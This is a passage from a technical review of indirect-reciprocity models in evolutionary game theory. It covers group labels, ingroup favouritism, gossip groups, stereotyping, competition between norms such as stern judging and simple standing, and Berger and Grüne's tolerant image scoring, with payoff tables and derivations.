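Masuda points out that r_in plays the same role here as the chance of knowing a recipient's reputation in models without groups, such as Nowak and Sigmund's. In those models, if each person can keep track of only a fixed number of others, that chance falls as the population grows, until cooperation fails. Group labels let help cross group boundaries, but they don't remove this limit, because the incentive to help still comes entirely from interactions in which people know each other personally.

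### Testing against whole groups

One deviant can't damage the group's shared reputation, but the group can lose its good reputation if all its members deviate. So a norm may resist every individual newcomer and still be displaced by a group whose members all behave differently.

For example, suppose outsiders judge every act between groups as good. Lone deviants still fail because their own group punishes them. But if a whole group stops helping outsiders, each member saves 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per round at r_in = 0.4, and the group keeps its good label. Its members earn 2.6, while everybody else earns 2. If the label rule instead counts these refusals as bad, the group gets a bad label, and each member loses 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 in help and earns only 0.8.

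There are 65,535 possible deviant groups, and it isn't obvious which ones a model should consider. Many would collapse because their own members could profit by deviating. Masuda used two scenarios.

In one case, the deviants come from inside the population. Masuda took the action rules that could spread among individuals if b · r_in fell below c, and supposed that one of them had taken over a group while the norm stayed the same. Of the 588 combinations, 440 resist such groups. Members always help each other in 270 of these, while in the other 170 people help only some of the time, even within their own group.

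In the other scenario, the deviant group immigrates from a different population and brings its own norm. The foreign population must be stable against lone newcomers, and it may consist purely of defectors. None of the 588 combinations does strictly better than every such group, but 140 do at least as well as all of them. Where an immigrant group did equally well, Masuda applied the second part of Maynard Smith's definition and checked which group would do better once the immigrants were the majority. The only remaining ties were between closely related combinations, such as when a group that judges its members by stern judging earns the same as one that uses simple standing. All 140 also belong to the 270.

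### Three stable outcomes

The 270 combinations fall into three classes. Insiders always help each other in all three, but the classes differ in how people treat outsiders. The table gives payoffs for b = 3 and c = 1, with the lone defector's payoff calculated from Masuda's equations.

| Outcome | Help for outsiders | Payoff | Norm follower / lone defector, r_in = 0.4 | Norm follower / lone defector, r_in = 0.3 |
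|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Always | b − c | 2.0 / 1.8 | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Partial ingroup favouritism | Half the time | (b − c)(1 + r_in)/2 | 1.4 / 1.26 | 1.3 / 1.37 |
| Perfect ingroup favouritism | Never | (b − c) · r_in | 0.8 / 0.72 | 0.6 / 0.63 |

All three outcomes are stable at r_in = 0.4 and unstable at 0.3, although their payoffs differ a lot. The exceptions are three of the 12 combinations that produce partial favouritism, which also need r_in to exceed a second threshold, about 0.41 for one of them and 0.5 for the other two. Below that threshold, a group that refuses insiders and helps outsiders can invade, so only nine of the 12 are stable at 0.4.

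Full cooperation accounts for 18 of the 270 combinations, partial favouritism for 12 and perfect favouritism for 240. The numbers in the immigration scenario are 8, 4 and 128. Many of the perfect favouritism norms differ only in how observers would judge help given to outsiders, which hardly matters when nobody gives such help. The high count therefore doesn't mean that favouritism is the most likely outcome.

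### What full cooperation asks of insiders

Full cooperation requires the label rule to be simple standing or stern judging. Under both rules, other groups condemn a group for refusing to help a good group but not for refusing to help a bad one. A group therefore keeps its good label if it helps outsiders and loses it if it stops.

A shared reputation gives the group a reason to help outsiders but gives its individual members none. Each member would prefer the others to do the helping, since the good label benefits everybody in the group equally. The outward rule solves this problem, but only if it is simple standing, stern judging or shunning, all of which condemn a member who refuses to help a good outside group. Insiders must therefore think badly of a neighbour whose refusal did not harm them directly. Masuda's explanation is that the refusal would hurt the group's reputation.

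The model doesn't show that individual insiders would want to judge this way. Judging doesn't reduce anyone's payoff, and every member of a group applies the same rules. An insider who overlooked a neighbour's refusal would lose nothing, since one person's leniency has no effect on the label. The immigration scenario does cover a whole group that becomes lenient, which does no better than the residents.

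Shunning does better here than in a population without groups, where it leaves half of the people with bad reputations. As an inside rule, it still gives a bad reputation to anyone who deals with a bad insider. But under full cooperation nearly all outside groups have good labels, so members can regain a good reputation by helping an outsider. If p is the share of members with a good reputation, ignoring errors, then p = r_in · p + (1 − r_in), which gives p = 1 as long as some meetings cross group boundaries.

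### How double standards produce favouritism

Perfect favouritism arises when a group condemns refusing a good insider but approves of refusing outsiders. A member who refuses an outsider then saves c and keeps a good reputation within the group, so refusing outsiders is always the better choice. Donors no longer look at the labels, so neither the labels nor the label rule affects behaviour.

This outcome is hard to leave because a group that starts helping outsiders on its own gets nothing back. Its members would lose another 0.6 per round and earn 0.2 instead of 0.8. Everybody would earn 2 under full cooperation. Masuda concludes that urging people to treat outsiders according to their reputation won't work unless the norm changes as well.

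Partial favouritism needs a different double standard, in which insiders and outsiders judge the same act differently. When a member refuses to help someone from a group with a bad label, the member's own group considers the refusal justified, but other groups count it against the member's group. This happens if the outward rule is simple standing or stern judging and the label rule is image scoring or shunning. Bad labels then spread, because each group that refuses a badly labelled one gets a bad label itself. With rare errors in both directions, half of the labels are bad at any time. Donors help good groups and refuse bad ones, so they help outsiders half the time, although they have no bias against outsiders as such.

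Masuda also analysed a variant in which other groups watch meetings between two members of the same group and update the group's label accordingly. In this variant, the four combinations that had produced partial favouritism in the immigration scenario produced full cooperation, probably because insiders nearly always help each other and this now repairs a damaged label. The variant had 725 combinations that were stable against lone newcomers. Of these, 144 survived the immigration scenario, 16 with full cooperation and 128 with perfect favouritism.

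### Using one rule for everything

To examine the case where people are unable or unwilling to hold several standards at once, Masuda required the resident population's rules to be the same as one another, but did not require this of the deviant groups.

Perfect favouritism disappears if the inside rule and the outward rule are the same. Under any inside rule that supports cooperation, a person who refuses to help a good person gets a bad reputation. If the same rule applies outward, a member who refuses to help a good group also gets a bad reputation. Members then gain by helping that group, because a good reputation within their own group is worth more than c.

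If the outward rule and the label rule are the same, partial favouritism disappears, because it requires the two rules to differ on whether refusing to help a group with a bad reputation is justified. Perfect favouritism survives, because insiders and outsiders can agree that refusing to help outsiders is fine.

If all three rules are equal, only full cooperation remains in both scenarios, and the common rule must be simple standing or stern judging. In the scenario without immigration, however, Masuda derives this only from the 270 combinations in which insiders always help each other. An appendix lists the other 170, which include shunning for all three purposes. Shunning is stable against home-grown deviant groups when b · r_in exceeds c and r_in is below one half, and under it people help insiders and outsiders equally, but only half the time. With b = 3, c = 1 and r_in = 0.4, everybody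 earns 1. A single standard therefore reliably removes favouritism, but may produce little cooperation if it is too harsh.

This suggests a way to reduce favouritism without telling people which standard is right. Masuda proposes that it may be enough to get them to judge all dealings by the same standard, whatever group the donor and the recipient belong to.

### Is a double standard necessary, or sufficient?

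Judging insiders and outsiders by different rules doesn't always lead to favouritism. Even in Masuda's model, a group can use stern judging among insiders and simple standing for dealings with outsiders and still cooperate fully. The outcome depends on whether the rule for outsiders condemns refusing to help an outsider with a good reputation.

Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, found more scope for double standards in a model without group reputations. Everyone's personal reputation is public to both groups, but observers can use one second-order rule for meetings within a group and another for meetings between groups. Donors can also take group membership into account. One of the two groups has 90% of the population, and the benefit is five times the cost. Smit and Santos tested all 65,536 combinations of a norm with a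 strategy for each group.

Some double standards produced a very unequal society in which the majority helped only its own members and the minority helped nobody. Average cooperation was still high, because 81% of random meetings are between two members of the majority. Other double standards led to high cooperation and nearly equal payoffs. The best results came from applying either simple standing or stern judging to meetings within groups and either rule to meetings between groups. Image scoring also worked well between groups if one of these two rules applied within them, which is useful in practice because image scoring doesn't require anybody to know an outsider's reputation.

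Favouritism can also arise without a double standard. In *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, Nakamura and Masuda (2012) studied groups that judge everybody by the same rule but share their opinions of individuals only internally. Assessment errors then lead groups to different opinions of the same person. Under stern judging, people almost always help insiders but help outsiders only half the time, even though they ignore group membership when deciding. Under simple standing, the gap is tiny when errors are rare. With infinitely many groups, cooperation under stern judging again requires b · r_in to exceed c.

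### Do people judge outsiders differently?

Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people pay more attention to a recipient's reputation when judging members of their own group. They assigned 604 Japanese participants to two artificial groups by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant rated 16 donors on a scale from 0 to 100. The descriptions differed in the donor's group, the recipient's group, the recipient's reputation and whether the donor gave.

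When a donor gave, the recipient's reputation affected participants' ratings of the donor by about 6 points more if donor and recipient were both in the participant's own group than if both were in the other group. When a donor refused, group membership had no credible effect on how much the recipient's reputation mattered. Participants rated refusing a good recipient about 16 points lower than refusing a bad one, whichever group they were judging.

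This is some evidence against a strong double standard in how people judge refusals, which Masuda's model needs. But the comparison was between two insiders and two outsiders, whereas favouritism in the model depends on how people judge an insider who refuses to help an outsider. The groups had also formed only minutes earlier and had no history with each other.

Older evidence fits the model better. Masuda discusses an experiment by Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr in Papua New Guinea, where bystanders could pay to punish a donor. They punished donors from their own group more than donors from another group. When the donor was from their own group, they punished more if the recipient was too. This pattern would be expected if people apply a strict standard to dealings inside the group and a looser one to dealings with outsiders. The model can't account for the study's main finding, that people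 punish more when the recipient belongs to their own group. It assumes infinitely many groups, so an observer almost never belongs to the recipient's group, and Masuda therefore gave such observers no rule of their own.

### Limits of the model

Assuming infinite groups simplifies the mathematics but may understate an individual's incentive to cooperate. In a clan of ten, a member who refuses to help an outsider risks damaging the shared reputation they also depend on. The condition b · r_in > c is therefore probably too strict for small groups, though Masuda doesn't calculate by how much.

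The analysis is also static, so it shows which populations would resist newcomers, but not how a population reaches such a state or which of the stable states is more likely. When Smit and Santos replaced the stability analysis with 50 agents who learned by trial and error, some norms that should have supported fair cooperation often failed to produce it, while stern judging and its close variants still worked.

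Masuda left out evolutionary dynamics partly to show that the mechanism doesn't depend on competition between groups, which would make cooperation easier. With r_in = 0.3, defectors can take over a group from within, but the group then earns less than its neighbours. If more successful groups replace less successful ones much faster than new defectors appear, cooperation can survive even though b · r_in is below c.

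Everyone in the model also shares one norm, which Masuda considers less plausible for a population divided into groups than for a mixed one. The ties in the immigration scenario suggest that some groups could use simple standing among their own members while others used stern judging, without harm. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022) let groups with different norms compete for members.

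Finally, Masuda assumes that people judge outsiders by a group label and doesn't ask whether they would gain by looking more closely. Answering that would require a model in which finding out an outsider's personal reputation lowers a player's payoff. Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) introduced this in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* and let the use of labels evolve. Later models mostly keep the groups fixed in advance, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*.

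## Group labels and group gossip in competition with personal reputations

A group can supply labels, of the kind Masuda studied, and gossip, a shared pool of opinions about people inside and outside the group. Either can compete with personal reputations or change them. Through gossip, a landlord's neighbours may agree that a particular tenant is unreliable, while people in the next valley think well of him.

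A group label gives less detailed information about a person than a personal reputation does, and gossip determines who agrees with whom about reputations. In the models below, cooperation among discriminators depends much more on whether they agree about reputations than on how detailed their information is.

### Labels against personal reputations

Kawakatsu and colleagues modelled a large population of two equal groups in which everybody plays the donation game with everybody. A discriminator uses the label of the recipient's group with probability ν, and the recipient's personal reputation otherwise. Looking up a personal reputation lowers the discriminator's payoff by η each time, while using a label does not. To set a group's label, an observer watches one random member make one decision, judges it, and applies the verdict to the whole group. People use labels for their own group too,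 unlike the donors in Masuda's model.

Labels and personal reputations can each be public, shared within each group, or private, which gives nine combinations. The first question was how much a population made up only of discriminators would cooperate at a fixed ν. With both error rates at 2%, the model's equations give these rates under stern judging:

| Who shares the information | Cooperation rate |
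|---|---|
| The whole population | 94% |
| Each of the two groups separately | 70% |
| Nobody | 49% |

The rates are the same whether everyone uses labels or everyone uses personal reputations, even though a label based on one person's act is a poor guide to the rest of the group. This is because discriminators need the donor and observer to agree about the recipient, and they can agree on a crude label as easily as on an accurate reputation. Labels therefore raise cooperation if people share them more widely than personal reputations, and lower it if less widely.

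Mixing group labels with personal reputations usually supports less cooperation than using either alone. If a donor refuses someone because of a bad group label, an observer who knows that the recipient's own record is good will condemn the refusal when updating the donor's personal reputation. When all information is public and everyone uses labels half the time, cooperation falls to 82%. But when both kinds of information are private, observers have no shared view for mixing to disrupt, so ν makes no difference.

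### Why people take up labels and keep them

Kawakatsu and colleagues then let ν evolve in small steps towards values that gave the individual a higher payoff. To see what drives the result, suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, with public personal reputations and private labels, so that personal reputations are better for cooperation.

If everyone uses personal reputations, a newcomer who switches to labels saves the look-up cost η. Labels that nobody acts on are no better than a coin toss, so the newcomer also refuses about half of all recipients, which saves another 0.45. But many of these refusals look unjustified, so the newcomer has a good reputation only about half the time and loses about 1.38 in help. Labels therefore spread only if η exceeds about 0.93, and cooperation then falls from 94% to 49%. People aren't worse off at that threshold, because the saving on look-ups roughly makes up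 for the lost cooperation.

Group labels do the most harm if η later falls. Once everyone uses labels, someone who starts checking personal reputations loses η and gains nothing, because nobody checks theirs. At η = 0.1, each person earns about 0.98 per round and would earn about 1.78 if everyone used personal reputations, but a small shift in that direction doesn't benefit those who make it.

Labels are also hard to displace when both kinds of information are public. A population that uses labels gives them up only when η drops below about 0.35, at which point ν falls abruptly from about 0.85 to 0. A population that uses personal reputations keeps them until η passes about 0.93.

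Labels also become more attractive when b is low relative to c and when errors are frequent. Assigning personal reputations to a group of 25 takes 25 observations, each of which can be wrong, while assigning a group label takes one. A good label can protect a member who fails to help by accident.

Kawakatsu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why stereotypes are so common. In small societies where nobody broadcasts reputations, opinions are effectively private, and any access cost makes full reliance on labels the only stable outcome. The habit could have survived into larger societies with institutions that publish reputations. This history is consistent with the model, but the model does not test whether it happened.

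### How labels let defectors in

All of this assumes that everyone discriminates. When Kawakatsu and colleagues added unconditional defectors (ALLD), a population that relied entirely on labels was never stable, whatever the access cost, because a defector gets the same help as everyone else in the group without giving any.

The baseline stability test gives a rough idea of how much stereotyping cooperation can survive. A good personal reputation matters only to donors who look at it, so it is worth (1 − ν)b instead of b. Ignoring errors and the access cost, helping pays only if

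(1 − ν) · b > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, ν has to stay below two thirds. In the full model with public information, discriminators were no longer stable at ν = 0.67. The share of donors who look at personal reputations plays the same role here as r_in in Masuda's condition.

Kawakatsu and colleagues describe stereotyping as a Trojan horse. When η is high enough, discriminators who use labels displace those who use personal reputations, and ALLD then displaces the label users. This happens even if the original population could have resisted a direct invasion by ALLD. Players who help only their own group can invade in the same way as ALLD.

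ALLC players also avoid the access cost, which weakens the argument. In a separate analysis with ALLC, ALLD and discriminators who never stereotype, cooperation was already lost at an η between 0.2 and 0.3. The Trojan horse needs an η of about 0.93 to displace a population of careful discriminators, so indiscriminate helpers, if present, would undermine cooperation at a much lower η. The analysis of defectors also covers only stern judging, and the model updates labels as quickly as personal reputations, although people tend to remember what fits a stereotype they already hold.

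### Labels that follow behaviour

Wei and colleagues (2026) attach labels to strategies, whereas the labels so far belong to groups that exist for other reasons. They define a strategy's standing as the long-run share of good reputations in a population that uses it. Everyone in their population uses the same strategy except for rare mutants. When a mutant is the donor, with probability ν it ignores the recipient's reputation and treats the recipient as good with a probability equal to the resident strategy's standing. If 96% of residents are good, a mutant that ignores a resident's reputation treats that resident as good 96% of the time.

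Wei and colleagues searched the 4,096 combinations of norm and action rule up to third order with b = 1.5, c = 1 and error rates of 0.02. They counted the evolutionarily stable combinations in which at least some people cooperate:

| ν | Stable cooperative combinations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 57 |
| 1 | 60 |

None of the original 25 combinations drops out as ν rises. Stereotyping allows a norm to support several cooperative strategies instead of at most one. Many of the additions aren't very cooperative, as 17 of the 35 new combinations at ν = 1 earn less than half of the maximum payoff b − c.

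Eight of the new combinations do about as well as the leading eight, with roughly 94% of the maximum payoff. Wei and colleagues call them the counterparts of the leading eight. Each has the same norm as one of the leading eight and differs only in what a donor with a bad reputation does on meeting a recipient with a bad reputation. Six of the leading eight refuse to help in this case, and their counterparts help. The other two help, and their counterparts refuse.

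The instruction for when two bad people meet has little effect, because such meetings are rare, but it matters enough for the leading strategy to invade its counterpart when nobody stereotypes. Under simple standing, for example, helping and refusing both earn a good reputation, so the strategy that refuses saves c and does slightly better.

Very little stereotyping is enough to reverse this. With errors of 0.02, about 4% of people are bad, so two bad people meet in about 0.16% of interactions, and the invader's advantage is about 0.0016 × c. But an invader who stereotypes sometimes refuses good recipients, losing b − c, and sometimes helps bad ones, losing c. Each mistake happens in about 4% of the cases in which the invader stereotypes, so the total loss is about 0.04 × ν × b. The loss equals the advantage at ν = 0.04 × c/b, or about 2.7%, which matches the leading term that Wei and colleagues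 derive. Under stern judging the threshold is about 3.3%.

The result is narrow because only the mutants stereotype, while the residents always look at personal reputations. The counterparts become stable because the model handicaps their challengers. A mutant who played the leading strategy and checked every recipient's personal reputation would still invade. Stereotyping doesn't improve protection against ALLD, since defectors refuse everybody and never use the information. The new combinations could already resist ALLD at ν = 0, but other cooperative strategies displaced them. The model therefore shows that a uniform population could cooperate in more ways than the standard analysis suggests, but it doesn't show that stereotyping makes cooperation safer.

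### A person's own experience of a group

In these models a label is a reputation, because it depends on what observers think of acts towards third parties. People can also generalise from how a group has treated them. Stewart and Raihani (2023), in *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping*, modelled this as group reciprocity. Each player's chance of helping a member of a group rises with the share of that group's members who helped the player in the previous round. This needs no observers, gossip or norm for judging refusals, but each member's behaviour matters less in a larger group. Mostly positive stereotypes survived in groups of up to about 50 people when the benefit of helping was 20 times its cost, but only up to about 10 when it was five times the cost. When players acted on everyone's average experience of a group instead of their own, they became less willing to help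 its members.

### Gossip that stops at the group's edge

Groups can also matter without labels. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, where people share opinions of individuals only within their own group, favouritism is strong under stern judging and tiny under simple standing. This difference comes from how a disagreement between two groups spreads.

Under stern judging, an observer approves of a donor from another group only if the two groups agree about the recipient. If they disagree, the donor either refuses to help someone the observer thinks is good or helps someone the observer thinks is bad, and the observer condemns the donor in both cases. Suppose each of two groups is mistaken about 2% of the people in a third group. They then disagree about nearly 4% of them, so each group wrongly condemns nearly 4% of the other's donors who meet someone from the third group. These wrong verdicts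 lead to new disagreements, and the process continues until each group's opinions of outsiders are no better than chance. Each group's opinions of its own members stay accurate, because its members always agree with each other.

Simple standing breaks this chain because it always counts helping as good, whatever the observer thinks of the recipient. A person with an undeserved bad name in another group can clear it by helping anyone. The gap between help for insiders and help for outsiders is about μ/r_in, where r_in is the share of meetings inside one's own group. With μ = 0.02 and r_in = 0.4, the gap is 5 percentage points, compared with 48 under stern judging. Nakamura and Masuda also mixed the two rules and found that favouritism grows steadily as observers use stern judging more often.

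Simple standing is instead vulnerable to invasion by ALLC. A discriminator saves c by refusing to help someone with a bad reputation in the discriminator's own group, but other groups may think well of that person and condemn the refusal. Their good opinion is worth (1 − r_in)b, so ALLC does better if (1 − r_in)b > c, which holds for b = 3, c = 1 and r_in = 0.4.

### How many gossip groups cooperation can survive

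Kessinger and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem for any number K of gossip groups in *Evolution of norms for judging social behavior*. With one group, reputations are public. As K grows, the model approaches fully private assessment. Everyone follows the same norm and stays in their group, but can copy the strategy of anyone who earns more.

More groups make cooperation harder to sustain because a donor's good deed impresses fewer people. Under stern judging, a discriminator has a good name with nearly everyone in their own group and with only half of the people elsewhere. Discriminators then earn less from each other, and a defector loses less by comparison. When errors are rare and people meet at random, the equations in both papers lead to the same condition for discriminators to resist ALLD:

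b/c > (K + 1)/2.

The condition is easier to satisfy when players meet insiders more often. The table uses Nakamura and Masuda's formula for stern judging to compare random meetings with a population where half of all meetings are between insiders.

| Gossip groups | Cooperation rate, random meetings | b/c needed, random meetings | b/c needed, half of meetings with insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
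| 3 | 67% | 2 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 60% | 3 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 55% | 5.5 | 1.93 |

In the main example of Kessinger and colleagues, where b = 2 and c = 1, stern judging could sustain cooperation with two groups, but cooperation soon became unstable with three or more. Under shunning, cooperation failed even faster. Simple standing supported cooperation with any number of groups. With five or more groups, ALLC players could invade, but the population settled at a stable mixture of ALLC and discriminators that still cooperated at a high rate. Under image scoring, the number of groups makes no difference, because observers ignore the recipient's reputation and so have no reason to disagree.

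Insularity, meaning less frequent contact with outsiders, helps for two reasons. More interactions take place between people who hold the same opinions, so discriminators have better reputations on average. Discriminators can also resist ALLD at a lower average reputation. With b = 2, strong insularity kept cooperation stable under stern judging with as many as five groups.

People in the model would also choose insularity for themselves. Under any norm where group membership affects payoffs, a mutant who avoids outsiders slightly more than others do can always invade, so the population becomes steadily more closed unless dealing with outsiders brings larger benefits than dealing with insiders. Kessinger and colleagues conclude that societies with many independent sources of moral judgment tend to become either uncooperative or tribal. They suggest that this may help to explain the rise of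 centralised states, but this is speculation because the model contains no state. *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* describes a related problem with small groups inside a larger one. People can earn a good local reputation by acting in ways that count as defection in the larger group, which can undermine large-scale cooperation even where the large group offers higher payoffs.

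### Why stern judging spreads from a minority

Kessinger and colleagues also let people change groups, so the norms compete. There are two gossip groups, each with its own norm, and everyone is a discriminator. Occasionally a person compares payoffs with someone else and may join that person's group, adopting its norm and all of its opinions.

If both groups have the same norm, the larger one nearly always takes over, because its members share their opinions with more of the people they meet. If the norms differ, a smaller group can win. To find out which norm is stronger, Kessinger and colleagues asked which group would grow if both started at the same size. Let g₁₂ be the share of group 1's members whom group 2 considers good, and define g₁₁, g₂₁ and g₂₂ in the same way. Group 1 grows if

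(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

The part with b − c compares the two groups' gains from help among their own members. Members of group 1 help each other at rate g₁₁, and each act of help costs the donor c and gives the recipient b. Group 1 therefore gains (b − c)g₁₁, and group 2 gains (b − c)g₂₂.

The part with b + c depends on how much each group helps the other. Group 2 helps members of group 1 at rate g₁₂. Each act of help gives a member of group 1 b and costs a member of group 2 c, so the gap between the groups shifts by b + c in group 1's favour. Help in the other direction, at rate g₂₁, shifts the gap by the same amount in group 2's favour. A group gains from this part if outsiders think better of its members than its members think of outsiders.

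The table applies the condition to a group 1 that uses stern judging, compared with each of the other norms in turn, with b = 2 and c = 1. The opinions come from Kessinger and colleagues' calculations with error rates of 0.02.

| Norm of group 2 | g₁₁ | g₂₂ | g₁₂ | g₂₁ | Inside the groups | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0 | +0.24 |
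| Image scoring | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.65 | +0.23 | +0.39 |
| Shunning | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.36 | +0.87 | −0.87 |

Stern judging has no advantage over simple standing within its own group, since both groups think well of their own members. It wins because people who use simple standing forgive more. They help 83% of the stern judges they meet (apart from occasional slips), while the stern judges help only 75% of them.

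Shunning is the only norm that competes closely with stern judging. Its followers think badly of nearly everybody, so they hardly help each other, but they receive help from stern judges and give almost none back. At b = 2 these two effects cancel in the rounded figures, and Kessinger and colleagues found that shunning comes out slightly ahead. But its advantage wouldn't last, because defectors can invade as the shunning group grows. At b = 5 the two effects sum to about 1.7 in favour of stern judging.

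Although stern judging is the stronger norm, it usually spreads only if its starting share is above a threshold, which is below one half. It can spread from any starting share only against image scoring. Insularity lowers the threshold further. Stern judging also had the advantage over the rest of the leading eight, except for one closely related third-order norm at low values of b.

In *Stern-Judging*, Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) had already found that stern judging emerges when selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Kessinger and colleagues object that in such models a winning group replaces another all at once, so individuals never choose a norm. In their own model, stern judging spreads through individual decisions.

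Nakamura and Masuda's results suggest that stern judging's advantage over simple standing depends on the benefit of cooperation. When 60% of meetings were between insiders, groups with stern judging always earned more than groups with simple standing at b/c = 2. At b/c = 6 they earned more only if enough groups already used stern judging, so whichever norm was common enough could persist. Kessinger and colleagues likewise found that stern judging needs a larger starting share against simple standing when b is higher. This makes sense because stern judges save the cost of helping outsiders, and that saving matters less when the benefit is large.

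Stern judging is therefore the best norm for winning members but one of the worst for a population that stays divided. In the contest for members, one group eventually absorbs the other, which ends the disagreements between them. If people keep their group identity, as they often do with religion or language, the disagreements remain and simple standing sustains more cooperation. Stern judging also needs the shared opinions that come with membership. When Kessinger and colleagues let people choose between norms but form every opinion privately, stern judging did poorly, and simple standing outcompeted the other second-order norms over a range of benefits.

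## Tolerating a few defections in a person's record

Image scoring gives separate gossip groups no reason to disagree, but *A tale of two defectors* showed that it fails once people make mistakes. Tolerant scoring is meant to fix this without second-order information. It is based on several of a person's past actions and overlooks a few refusals.

Ulrich Berger introduced tolerant scoring in *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity* (2011). Suppose a villager wants to borrow a ladder. The owner asks two people whether the villager helped them when they needed something, and refuses only if both say no. Later models of private reputations use a similar rule called "look twice, forgive once".

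Berger tested tolerant players only against ALLC and ALLD, and assumed that errors are rare. Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, argued that these two rival strategies are too few for a convincing test. They extended the analysis to any number of observed actions and any level of tolerance.

### The cooperation function

In Berger and Grüne's model, an infinite population plays the donation game. A donor who means to help fails with probability ε, for example because they lack money, and nobody helps by accident. Before acting, the donor sees n actions sampled at random from everything the recipient has done as a donor, and helps if at most k of them were defections. A player with k = n always helps (ALLC), and one with k = −1 never does (ALLD). Strict players have k = 0 and help only if the sample contains no defections.

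If the recipient has helped in a share p of past meetings, the donor helps with probability

f_k(p) = (1 − ε) · [chance of at most k defections among n actions],

where each sampled action is a defection with probability 1 − p. Written out, the bracket is the sum of C(n, j) · p^(n−j) · (1 − p)^j for j from 0 to k, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j actions out of n. Berger and Grüne call f_k the cooperation function. The table gives some values for ε = 0.1.

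| Recipient's past helping rate p | n = 1, k = 0 | n = 2, k = 1 | n = 5, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Suppose everybody uses the same rule. If people have helped at rate p so far, they now help at rate f_k(p). The average helping rate rises when f_k(p) is above p and falls when it is below, so it settles at a fixed point, where f_k(p) = p.

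With one observation, f_0(p) = (1 − ε)p. This is below p at every positive helping rate p, so cooperation decays to zero for any error rate ε above zero. If donors see only the latest action, the helping rate falls by a tenth each round at ε = 0.1 and is below half of its starting value after seven rounds. If donors sample from the whole past, the decline is much slower because old good deeds stay in the record, but cooperation still decays to zero.

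With two observations and one forgiven defection, f_1(p) = (1 − ε)p(2 − p). This is above p at low rates, so cooperation grows from any positive starting level until it reaches

p* = (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε),

which is 8/9 for ε = 0.1. The maximum possible is 0.9, so tolerant players lose very little.

For larger samples the curve is usually S-shaped. It is flat near zero and near one, because donors nearly always refuse people who rarely help and nearly always help people who rarely refuse. It is steepest at (n − k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for n = 5 and k = 2. With these values and ε = 0.1, the curve has three fixed points. Those at zero and about 0.89 are stable, and the one at about 0.58 is unstable. A population whose members have helped in fewer than about 58% of their meetings therefore falls into defection, while one above that level recovers. Berger and Grüne avoid the fall into defection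 by assuming that donors treat newcomers as if they had always helped.

Strict players can't sustain cooperation, whatever the sample size, because f_0(p) = (1 − ε)pⁿ is always below p. Every more tolerant rule can sustain it if errors are rare enough.

### Why both stricter and more lenient newcomers lose

Consider one newcomer in a population that has settled at the cooperative fixed point p*. If the newcomer helps at rate x, others help the newcomer at rate f_k(x), and the newcomer earns

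b · f_k(x) − c · x.

Only the newcomer's helping rate affects this payoff. Whom the newcomer helps makes no difference, because observers only count how often they help. There is therefore a best helping rate, and the residents are safe if it matches their own.

Helping a little more lowers a player's payoff by c per unit of x and raises it by b times the slope of the curve. The residents' rate, p*, is the best one if the slope there equals c/b. Because the curve bends downwards around p*, a newcomer who helps more often gives up more than it gains, and one who helps less often loses more than it saves. A newcomer who helps very rarely is on the flat lower part of the curve and gets almost no help back.

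Berger and Grüne prove this for every sample of at least two actions and every k between 1 and n − 1 that can sustain cooperation when the whole population uses it. They show that the curve lies below its tangent at p* everywhere except at p* itself, so when c/b equals the tangent's slope, every other helping rate earns strictly less than p*. Small changes in c/b don't reverse this advantage, so the rule is also stable for a range of c/b around that slope.

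This argument fails for a single observation because f_0(p) is then a straight line. If helping a little more is worth the cost at one point on the line, it is worth the cost at every point, so the best rate of helping is either the highest possible or zero. A discriminator helps at a rate between these two, so it is never the best.

### The case of two observations

With n = 2 and k = 1, the slope at p* is 2ε, which is 0.2 when ε = 0.1 and p* = 8/9. The exact range of stability depends on how far the nearest rivals' helping rates are from p*, since newcomers can't choose an arbitrary helping rate. ALLC players help at rate 0.9 and strict players at rate 0.9 · (8/9)² ≈ 0.71.

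- Compared with a tolerant player, an ALLC player helps 1.11 percentage points more often and receives help 0.21 points more often. This is worth it if c/b is below 0.21/1.11 = 0.19.
- A strict player helps 17.8 points less often and receives help 6.4 points less often. This is worth it if c/b is above 6.4/17.8 = 0.36.

Tolerant scoring is therefore stable if c/b is between 0.19 and 0.36. The next table shows payoffs per meeting for b = 3 and three costs, which put c/b below, inside and above this range.

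| Newcomer or resident | Helps | Receives help | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant (resident) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 2.222 | 1.778 | 1.600 |
| ALLC | 0.900 | 0.891 | 2.223 | 1.773 | 1.593 |
| Strict | 0.711 | 0.825 | 2.119 | 1.764 | 1.621 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ALLD never comes close to invading, because two actions sampled from a defector's record are always both defections. The threats come from strategies that resemble the resident one, and the differences are small.

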